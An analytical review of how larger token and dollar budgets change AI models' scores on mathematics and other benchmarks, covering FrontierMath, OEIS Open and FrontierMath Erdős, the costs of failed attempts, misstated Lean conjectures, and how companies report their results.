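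Feedback made little difference on FrontierMath. Models that received it scored 4.4 points higher, but about half of that gap was already there at the first submission, before any feedback. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Feedback that a long symbolic answer is wrong signals that the model should keep looking, but doesn't identify the mistake. Of the gains from resubmitting, 90% came within the first three submissions.

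### One long run or ten short ones

In the same runs, it made almost no difference whether 10 million tokens were spent serially or in parallel. One run of 10 million tokens solved 62.5% of problems on average, while ten runs of one million tokens solved 65.3% at least once, a difference of two of the 72 combinations of model and problem. Compared with a single run of one million tokens, the serial gain was 11.7 points and the parallel gain was 14.4. With a total budget below about 9 million tokens, one long run did better.

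For GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the long run was still ahead at 10 million tokens. The ten short runs were the first million tokens of the ten long ones, so for each of these models, at least one problem must have gone unsolved in the first million tokens of all ten runs and then been solved later in at least one of them. This is direct evidence that longer attempts can solve problems that repeated short attempts do not. On Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro and ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 had solved almost the same problems.

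It also weakens one reading of GPT-5's 32 runs. A curve that levels off as a model makes more attempts of the same length does not show that longer attempts would level off at the same score. GPT-5 itself is a poor example, since it also flattened early in the AISI study, but the later models might well have solved more in long runs than in many short ones. (Serial and parallel spending present the same choice in formal proving.)

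### Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench

Larger token budgets affected scores very differently on two benchmarks that models took without tools. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many subjects, and McFadyen and colleagues used 100 that require an exact answer rather than a multiple-choice selection. HealthBench measures how well responses to medical conversations meet criteria written by doctors.

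| | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Usual budget (tokens) | 1 million | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Full budget (tokens) | 10 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Gain with feedback | 11.9 points | 15.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain without feedback | 11.4 points | 8.3 points | 0.1 points |
| One run with the full budget | 62.5% | 41.7% | 50.1% |
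| Ten runs sharing the full budget | 65.3% | 60.6% | 78.4% |

Averaged over both conditions, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 11.9 points, almost the same as on FrontierMath, but over a 78-fold increase in budget rather than a tenfold one. That is about 1.9 points per doubling of the budget, compared with 3.5 on FrontierMath.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 22% for "maths and academic tasks", naming Humanity's Last Exam with up to 5 million tokens. This figure is hard to reconcile with 11.9 points unless it is a relative increase, perhaps one that includes FrontierMath, where the rise from 50.8% to 62.5% is a relative increase of 23%.

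Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from more tries. About 24% of first submissions were correct. Resubmitting added 9 points without feedback and 25 points with it, and models needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of that gain. Many of these submissions were short answers, and a model told that one candidate is wrong can try the next. Ten short runs also did far better than one long run, overtaking it at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens.

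No model's score on Humanity's Last Exam leveled off before the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six models' scores leveled off before 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving. With feedback, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4, the oldest model in the study, were both still improving at the limit.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the remaining budget added almost nothing. The best of ten runs still scored much higher than a single run, as on other benchmarks. Unreliable grading may explain part of this gain, since GPT-4o-mini's scores often differed from those of two stronger graders by 0.2 or more on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but they don't cancel when only the best of ten answers counts. FrontierMath avoids this problem because a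 program checks the answers.

### Newer models and larger budgets

AISI's most consequential claim is that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so tests at a small fixed budget understate progress. The FrontierMath results support this claim, but not strongly. The six models form 15 pairs, and in 14 of them the newer model scored higher at 10 million tokens. In 12 of the 15, the newer model gained more per tenfold increase in budget, measured from the budget at which each model began solving problems to the budget at which its curve flattened. If release date made no difference, chance would produce at least 12 such pairs about 7% of the time.

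On Humanity's Last Exam, the same comparison shows almost no trend, with the newer model gaining faster in 8 of 15 pairs. The strongest evidence that newer models gain faster comes from AISI's cybersecurity tasks, where ten models attempted 71 tasks and the rate of gain rose almost perfectly in line with release date. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

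McFadyen and colleagues also measured which problems a model could solve separately from how reliably it solved them. They counted a problem as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. In their fitted trend for FrontierMath, the chance that a problem was within reach rose by 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, equivalent to seven to eight more of the twelve problems. Reliability on problems within reach rose by about 60 points. The newer models did not use significantly fewer tokens on the problems they solved.

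Training may explain why some models plateau earlier than others. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes some models that benefit from extra computation only up to the amount they used per task in training, and others that keep improving well beyond it. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were the first kind, and that laboratories began to master the second only in the past year. The early plateaus of Opus 4 and GPT-5 fit this account, but outsiders can't check it because companies don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training.

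### Twelve public problems

All the FrontierMath results come from twelve problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 14 points as an estimate of performance on similar problems. Each problem accounts for 60 of the 720 runs, so two problems that usually take more than a million tokens to solve could have produced all 84 late successes. Large budgets helped on some problems, but the study can't establish how common such problems are in the full benchmark.

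The twelve problems are the public samples, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, while official scores use only the private problems. The samples also seem easier for models. The six models averaged 51% on them within a million tokens, slightly more than the 50% GPT-5.4 Pro scored on the private problems of Tiers 1–3 (v1), even though the six include much older models. Resubmission raised their average by only a few points.

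McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have seen the public problems in training. This could have raised the models' scores, but it is a less plausible explanation for their steeper curves. A model that has memorized an answer should produce it early in the run, which would raise its score at small budgets and leave less to gain from large ones.

The paper does not specify the version of FrontierMath, and the number of problems doesn't identify it, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the same number of public problems. The dates suggest v1, since Epoch released v2 on 12 June 2026 and McFadyen and colleagues last consulted a cited web page in mid-May. They loaded the problems from a local file, which may or may not have included Epoch's January correction to one of the samples.

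Faulty problems could have lowered the scores, though less than in the benchmark as a whole. The average score was 62.5%, so at most four of the twelve problems can have been impossible to get right. Five (42%) would have limited the average to 58%.

The reasoning limit may matter more. Each call to a model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues chose this limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, but FrontierMath problems might benefit from much longer uninterrupted reasoning. The total budget also includes input tokens, which leaves less for reasoning. If the harness counts the whole context again at every call, a model with a nearly full context would use up 10 million tokens in about 77 calls, with at most 1.2 million tokens of reasoning. The curves may therefore understate what the models could do with the same number of tokens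 in a different harness.

### Curves or single scores

AISI concludes that evaluators should publish scores as a curve over token budgets. If a score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and anyone who uses it to judge a risk may underestimate what the model could do for a user with a larger token budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, the AI researcher Noam Brown also argued for curves because single numbers obscure trends that matter for capability and safety.

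A fixed budget also tends to cut off the longest tasks first. On cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, and millions for work that takes an hour. By that rule, a FrontierMath problem that takes an expert several hours would need several million tokens, well above the usual limit. But models solved half of the public problems within one million tokens, so the rule probably overestimates the tokens needed for mathematics, or at least for these samples.

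This relationship makes rising budgets harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. A newer model that uses 8 million tokens on a problem its predecessor could not solve at all is not necessarily less economical.

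According to METR, a model's score at one fixed budget is enough for most readers if its curve reliably levels off at fairly low spending. HealthBench meets that condition when a model makes a single long run. FrontierMath does not meet it for newer models, whose scores were generally still rising at ten times the usual budget. METR also discusses reporting the score at the plateau, which is impossible when the curve has not levelled off.

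METR also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as people given the same amount of money. Calculating it for FrontierMath would require human scores at several budgets, but the eight teams that Epoch tested all had 4.5 hours.

A low fixed token budget can even help when models have nearly saturated a test. METR cites an AISI cybersecurity evaluation capped at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to estimate their limits. The strongest models have now nearly saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 as well.

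Cost is the main practical objection to plotting scores against token budgets. The METR blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher…* (2026), attributes low budgets to the price of running many attempts at many tasks. He suggests running a model until its score levels off or it has cost more than a person would. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. The institute has released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

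*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes testing at a well-justified minimum budget and checking how much the results change at other budgets, which takes less compute than measuring a full curve. Its evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which agents received up to 32 times the original time limit. The time limit caused most of the gap between harnesses, which supports the paper's description of any fixed budget as "an arbitrary operating point". Correcting faulty tasks also changed some agents' curves more than others'. The same may be true of FrontierMath, where a uniform adjustment for faulty problems is only an approximation.

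A curve still depends on how the model may spend its tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score was 42% when 5 million tokens went to one run and 61% when the same total was split across ten. Published results often omit the details needed to tell such cases apart. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% gave no token budget and 46% did not state how many submissions a model could make. Evaluators who publish a single score could report both details, and the share of runs cut off by the token limit, without extra runs.

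## Conjectures from the integer-sequence encyclopedia at up to $200 each

Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski released the OEIS Open benchmark in August 2026. Unlike FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4, it consists of open conjectures, 492 in all, and it sets the reasoning budget in dollars per conjecture.

The conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. Neil Sloane began collecting the sequences as a graduate student in 1964, and the database had 397,811 entries by July 2026, according to *OEIS-Equiv* (2026). Contributors often add conjectures to an entry, for example that a certain formula always gives a whole number. Volunteer editors review the submissions.

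### From encyclopedia entries to Lean statements

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, started with 2,649 open OEIS conjectures. They used Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof, and a Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean. Eight of the translations stopped working after a Lean upgrade, which left 492. The set is not a random sample of open problems, because the selection favored ones that a machine might solve.

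Before attempting a conjecture, the team's proving agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. This check catches errors in the definition of the sequence but not in the statement of the conjecture.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran general-purpose models on these statements without changing them. A model gets a command line, a text editor, Lean, some mathematical software and a tool that reports its remaining budget, but no internet access. As in FrontierMath Erdős, it must prove the conjecture or its negation. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's workspace. A clean copy of Lean compiles it elsewhere, and then a program called SafeVerify checks it.

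Adamczewski rechecked one model's submissions with a second program, Comparator. Comparator rejected submissions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check. The choice of checker therefore had little effect on the count of resolved conjectures, which fell from 147 to 144.

### Scores at $50 and $200

Each model made one attempt per conjecture. Spending per attempt was capped at $50 on the full set and $200 on OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of 100 conjectures.

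| Model | Full set, $50 | Lite, $200 | Average cost of a success on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 44% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 28–29% | $9 |

The ranges cover three versions of the agent. The average costs exclude failed attempts, which usually ran until the budget was used up. If Opus 4.8's failures on the full set cost $50 each, the total cost was about $127 per resolved conjecture.

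Because Lite is a random subset, Adamczewski scales up its best score and expects that $200 per conjecture would resolve about 216 of the 492, compared with 147 at $50. That estimate is probably too high, because Lite seems to be somewhat easier than the full set by chance. In its $50 run on the full set, Opus 4.8 resolved 35 of the Lite conjectures that Fable 5 also resolved, so it solved at least 35% of Lite but only 30% of the full set. Lowering Fable's 44% on Lite by the same five points gives about 190 conjectures. The rise from 30% to 44% therefore overstates the effect of quadrupling the budget, and the two scores also come from different models.

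### What each doubling bought

Within each run, Adamczewski found that the solve rate rose roughly log-linearly with spending, by about ten points per tenfold increase, or three per doubling, with no clear plateau up to $200. As in the AISI study, he took the scores for all smaller budgets from a single run, and a model told it had less money might have behaved differently.

His list of resolved conjectures shows the growth in more detail. It gives the costs of the 100 most expensive of the 153 conjectures that Opus 4.8 resolved on the full set or Fable 5 resolved on Lite. The table counts those that cost $50 or less to resolve. Opus resolved all but about three of them.

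| Spending limit per conjecture | Resolved | Share of 492 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 63 | 12.8% | – |
| $6 | 83 | 16.9% | 4.1 points |
| $12 | 106 | 21.5% | 4.7 points |
| $25 | 129 | 26.2% | 4.7 points |
| $50 | 147 | 29.9% | 3.7 points |

The gains average 4.3 points per doubling. The last gain is the smallest, but resolving 18 conjectures instead of 23 could easily be due to chance. These figures slightly overstate Opus's performance at low budgets, because the list gives the lower of the two costs when both models resolved a conjecture.

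Above $50, only Fable 5's run on Lite counts. Fable resolved two conjectures at $50 to $100 each and four at $100 to $200 each, none of which Opus had resolved. It therefore gained at least six points over two doublings, which matches Adamczewski's rate.

If that rate held, the next ten points would require a cap of $2,000 per conjecture, or about $1,000 at the steeper rate in the table. Most of the extra money would go on failed attempts. Assuming every failed attempt ran to its cap, raising Fable's limit from $50 to $200 cost about $8,700 across Lite, or some $1,450 for each of the six extra conjectures resolved. Raising it to $2,000 would cost nearly $9,000 for each of the next ten conjectures. At ten points per tenfold increase, resolving all of Lite would take a cap of about $80 million per conjecture, so the straight line can't be used to predict results at budgets far beyond those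 tested.

Extra attempts by other models added much less. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), a post to a mailing list for OEIS contributors, gives a total of 160 conjectures across all experiments. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the full set, GPT-5.6 Sol on Lite and all the alternative agents therefore added no more than about seven to the 153. These models were mostly weaker than Fable 5, so this isn't a clean test of many attempts against one long one. It does show that largely the same conjectures are easy for all the models.

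### Simple agents and elaborate ones

Tsoukalas and colleagues had already tried the same 492 conjectures with AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system. In it, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise partial proofs from a shared database, a cheaper model ranks the drafts by how promising they look, and AlphaProof, a specialised prover, tries to fill the gaps. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 conjectures (9%), compared with 147 for Opus 4.8. Its developers told Adamczewski that each success cost roughly $10 on average, about the same as for Opus.

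The comparison favours the simple agent in two ways. Opus 4.8 came out three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nobody ran either model in the other's harness. The two counts may also follow different rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues count proofs of conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved, while Adamczewski counts every proof the checker accepts. If the manual review excluded some proofs, 44 is too low to compare with 147.

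Their own experiments suggest that the model matters more than the system built around it. A basic agent using the same Gemini model solved all nine of the Erdős problems that the full system had solved. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. With smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine in 100 attempts at each. The test also favoured the full system, because it excluded any problem that only the basic agent could solve.

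Adamczewski tried two additions to his own agent on Lite. One gave it an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and the other let it delegate work to subagents, store notes and keep a to-do list. Neither made a noticeable difference to any of the three models tested. With 100 conjectures, the test could have missed a benefit of two or three points, but not a large one.

It is surprising that the library didn't help, because Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician seemed to gain from looking up theorems on FrontierMath. One reason may be that less has been written about the OEIS conjectures. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence has no links or references.

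### Misstated and obscure conjectures

Some of the Lean statements do not match what the mathematician conjectured. One conjecture concerns the greatest number of regions that overlapping pentagrams can divide the plane into. Its Lean version replaced the drawings with plain numbers and included the conjectured maximum in the definition, so the "proof" contains no geometry. Another concerns whether a sequence matches one printed in a paper, but its Lean version defined the printed sequence as a copy of the first.

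OEIS contributors soon found more faulty disproofs. Antti Karttunen pointed out that the disproof of one of his conjectures was wrong because the AI had confused two sequences. D. S. McNeil found a conjecture about positive integers that a model had "disproved" using zero as a counterexample.

Adamczewski advised treating anything settled for less than $5 with scepticism, which covers at least 68 of the 153 conjectures on his list. The rule is rough, because the pentagram proof cost $10 and many cheap proofs are probably fine.

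Faulty problems raise scores here, whereas they lowered them on FrontierMath. A misstated conjecture is often trivially true or trivially false, and a model gets credit either way. Most of these conjectures are probably cheap to resolve, so they raise the start of the curve more than its slope. If conjectures that cost $3 or less were excluded, the table above would still show 84 resolved for between $3 and $50.

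Correctly stated conjectures can also be easy. Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of the set, and Adamczewski thinks most of the 492 have received little attention. One of Sun's conjectures was that every integer above 1 is a sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a particular kind. It fails at 800,322,180, and the disproof cost $7. The four conjectures that cost over $100 to resolve are all by Peter Bala and concern divisibility by high powers of primes. One is that the p-th term of a sequence minus the first is divisible by p⁵ for every odd prime p. The proof consists of long expansions of binomial coefficients in which the unwanted terms cancel.

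Recent conjectures from research papers show a similar mixture. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 200 randomly sampled conjectures to OpenAI models in up to three passes, using a stronger model each time. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 82 conjectures in the first pass, 26 in the second and 17 in the third, and an AI reviewer accepted 84% of these proposed results. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were objects that a specialist would routinely try, and one proposed counterexample was a graph with a single vertex. The accepted counterexamples from the third pass typically took more work to find or justify.

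The median costs of the three passes add up to only about $3. At that cost, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had resolved 13% of the OEIS set. The models wrote ordinary prose, though, and no expert checked the results. The cost of writing a proof in Lean probably explains part of the difference.

### How a spread of difficulty makes a straight line

A mixture of easy and hard problems can by itself make scores grow log-linearly with budget. Suppose each conjecture costs a fixed amount to resolve, and a model resolves it whenever the budget covers that amount. The score at each budget is then just the share of conjectures that cost that much or less. If as many cost between $2 and $20 as between $20 and $200, the score rises by the same number of points over both ranges.

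The prices need not be spread perfectly evenly. The table shows two constructed sets of prices, each with a median of $1,000 and a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. One standard deviation is a factor of 10,000 in the wide set and about three in the narrow set.

| Budget per problem | Wide set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25% | 0% |
| $20 | 34% | 0% |
| $200 | 43% | 8% |
| $2,000 | 53% | 73% |
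| $20,000 | 63% | 99.5% |

The score on the wide set rises nine or ten points with each tenfold increase in budget and shows no plateau in the table, much like the score on OEIS Open. The score on the narrow set rises from near zero to nearly 100% within two such increases, even though the model follows the same rule on every problem in both sets.

Luck affects these results only slightly. If a model has a constant chance of success per dollar, its chance of having solved a given problem rises from 10% to 90% as the budget grows 22-fold, which is a small part of the wide set's range. Differences in difficulty between problems also explain the slow growth that Schaeffer and colleagues found for repeated attempts.

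OEIS Open's steady growth is therefore weak evidence that models will keep solving more research mathematics in general as budgets grow. The conjectures Gemini selected range from accidental tautologies to serious number theory, so the results should follow a fairly straight line as long as each budget increase brings some new conjectures within reach. GPT-5's pass@N curve on FrontierMath flattened because few problems remained that it could solve with more attempts. Results up to $200 don't show whether OEIS Open has a similar gap at $500 or $5,000. Some of the unresolved conjectures may imply famous open problems, and the benchmark gives no credit for proving that they do.

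How much scores rise with budget also depends on who chose the problems. When Adamczewski and Bloom kept only difficult and interesting Erdős problems, one of five models scored 3% at $300 per problem and the other four scored zero.

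## FrontierMath Erdős at $300 per problem and beyond

The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős come from erdosproblems.com, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which listed 652 unsolved problems in August 2026. Bloom picked the ones he found most difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI announced the first results on 1 September 2026. Five models had each tried once to settle every conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

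### Two conjectures out of 68

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

One of the two, problem 74, is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be arbitrarily close to splitting into two groups with no edges inside either group, yet still need infinitely many colours if joined points must have different colours. Astra proved that three colours are enough once the graph is close enough to splitting this way. The other, problem 126, is about the sums of all pairs of n different whole numbers. Astra proved that the number of primes dividing at least one of these sums grows faster than log n, as Erdős had hoped.

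The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. At that rate, $300 lasts about 20 hours, so the 72-hour limit hardly mattered. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, so the budget covers at most six million output tokens.

Astra's lead of two conjectures means more than it normally would on a set this small, because Astra solved both problems again every time Epoch retried them, always for under $300. A model of equal ability would almost certainly have solved them too, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed on both, even though the same money bought it roughly twice as many tokens.

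The score is weaker evidence about important open problems in general. With two successes in 68, the true rate on similar problems could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. One lucky proof could also add 4.4 points, more than Astra's whole score, because three of the conjectures concern whether the chromatic number of the plane is exactly 5, 6 or 7, and a proof of any one would settle all three.

Bloom also had to choose from problems that AI had not yet solved. Problems 90, 146 and 183 were famous open problems in their fields until OpenAI's models solved them between May and August 2026. An internal version of Astra solved 146 and 183. If Bloom had made his list in July, it might well have included those two, and Astra would have scored higher.

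### The pricing correction

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the harness priced its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs from the token counts and kept only the solutions that had cost $300 or less. This removed one success from the score, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405.

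Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

The recalculation could not fully recreate a $300 test, because when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

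The mistake also produced the experiment's cleanest evidence of how budget affects scores, because the model, harness and conjectures stayed the same. Astra had resolved two conjectures by $300 and three by about $560. Nearly doubling the budget therefore added 1.5 percentage points, compared with three or four points per doubling on the easier OEIS conjectures. But a gain of one conjecture is too small to establish a rate.

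### Larger budgets and more attempts

Epoch made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring graphs that nearly split in two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
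| 126 | Primes dividing sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | Graphs with enough edges to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Possible growth rates for the number of edges in a graph that avoids a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five on each, and solved none of them.

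Astra had several ways to solve each of the two problems it solved every time. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. A problem that can be solved in several ways should be easier to solve reliably, but five problems are too few to test this.

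Few of the other 56 conjectures can have been as solvable as problem 548 under these conditions. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time, but it would fail all nine attempts at three such conjectures less than 3% of the time. Astra could easily have failed to solve conjectures on which its chances were much lower.

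The extra successes were expensive, as the table shows. The middle row is estimated from the actual cost of the attempts in the benchmark run.

| Attempts counted | Total spending | Resolved | Cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, up to $300 per attempt | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| Benchmark run, up to about $560 per attempt | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

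Going from two resolved conjectures to five cost an average of about $67,000 per additional conjecture. The third cost about $17,000, while the fourth and fifth cost over $90,000 each. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $5,000, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts.

Much of the money seems to have gone to long attempts. The extra spending averages about $1,400 for each of the roughly 130 completed attempts beyond the benchmark run, or somewhat less if crashed attempts used some of it. But Astra solved each of the five conjectures at least once for $617 or less. The only success above that price was the second disproof of problem 1, which took 84 hours. The lack of other successes at higher prices could be an early sign of a plateau, or it could be chance.

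These results don't justify fitting a curve of successes against budget, because Epoch changed the budget, the agent's setup and the number of attempts at the same time, and infrastructure failures ended some attempts early. Adamczewski and Bloom give individual costs only for the successes, and a failed attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how much it had spent when it stopped. Problem 571, for example, was solved in one of three attempts, at a cost of $617. One of the failures, the benchmark attempt, ended before it had spent that much. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic study of how much larger budgets and extra attempts each add.

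### OpenAI's ten results of August

AI companies' own announcements tend to make open problems look cheaper to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presented results from an internal version of Astra on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, or an average of $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, took the figure to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but OpenAI's wording supports the $200 average. At Astra's later prices, the average would be about $400.

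Astra's successes on FrontierMath Erdős cost a similar amount, $326 on average. However, the Erdős attempts had to produce a Lean proof, while OpenAI's estimate covers only finding the solutions. OpenAI's staff then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean proofs afterwards.

Neither average includes failures. For FrontierMath Erdős, the failures are public, and including them raises the cost per resolution from hundreds of dollars to at least $10,000. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried in August, as Willison pointed out. At $400 per problem, the ten solutions would have cost $2,000 apiece if it had tried 50 problems and $40,000 apiece if it had tried 1,000. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, has complained more generally that successes are announced and failures are not.

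In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown added that it had not spent much on each and could spend much more.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by a newer internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, treat each group as one problem and count 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000 problems attempted. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

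OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computation equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

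The average covers only the problems the model got a result on. If it spent the same amount on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The real cost could be higher, because failed attempts often run longer than successful ones. On FrontierMath Erdős, for example, every failed attempt in the benchmark run used its whole budget. Even so, the range includes the $10,000 per resolution that Epoch measured with Astra.

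In one of the most important results, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computation than the three-hour average. If they are right, the average is a poor guide to how much computation the hardest results need.

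OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much the choice of prompt mattered for the rest, or how the chance of success varied with the budget.

### From five solved problems to seventeen

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The page lists these solutions separately from official scores, which still require one attempt within the $300 limit.

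Astra's extra attempts account for five of the 17. The other 12 were among the 63 conjectures it had failed to solve, and it must have failed two or more times on at least five of those 12. More than $200,000 of failed attempts had therefore shown only that Astra was unlikely to solve these conjectures in Epoch's harness, not that they were beyond AI.

A bigger budget is not the most likely explanation for OpenAI's later successes. Its average result cost an estimated $100 to $1,000, while Epoch's extra attempts averaged about $1,400. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the Erdős problems and may have spent more on them. But it also used a newer model, which did not have to produce a Lean proof within a fixed budget.

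The published solutions will make future tests harder to interpret. None of the models Epoch had evaluated by 29 October had a published training cutoff later than June, and all the solutions appeared after that month. Later models may learn the proofs from their training data, so Epoch can compare them only on the conjectures still open at their cutoff. Those conjectures will probably be the harder ones, so a model's score on them will understate how it would have done on the original 68.

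### How much formalization adds to the cost

Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers scores on FrontierMath Erdős substantially, though Epoch did not measure by how much. A common obstacle is that Lean's library lacks a theorem the proof depends on, as with the unit distance proof.

Most of Astra's five solutions avoided long arguments. The proofs for problems 74 and 126 use only elementary methods, and Bloom calls the proof of problem 548 "surprisingly short and elegant". That proof counts the same collection of objects in two ways and compares the totals. Bloom found only the proof of problem 571 especially difficult. One would expect this pattern if formalization kept longer arguments out of reach, but short proofs are also easier to find.

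OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of how much a Lean requirement would lower the score. Only 42% of the 372 problems with a result had a complete Lean proof by 10 October. Counting only those would have cut the share of the 4,000 problems solved from 9% to 4%. The true effect could be smaller, because OpenAI was still adding formal proofs, or larger, because the model didn't have to fit the formal proof into the same budget as the discovery.

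### A better model or a larger budget

On FrontierMath Erdős, the choice of model mattered most for the two problems that Astra solved every time. It disproved problem 74 for as little as $47, while four other models failed with a $300 budget. With a larger budget and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more conjectures at a much higher cost. Epoch did not give the other models the same extra attempts, so it is unknown whether they would have solved anything for $600 or $1,400.

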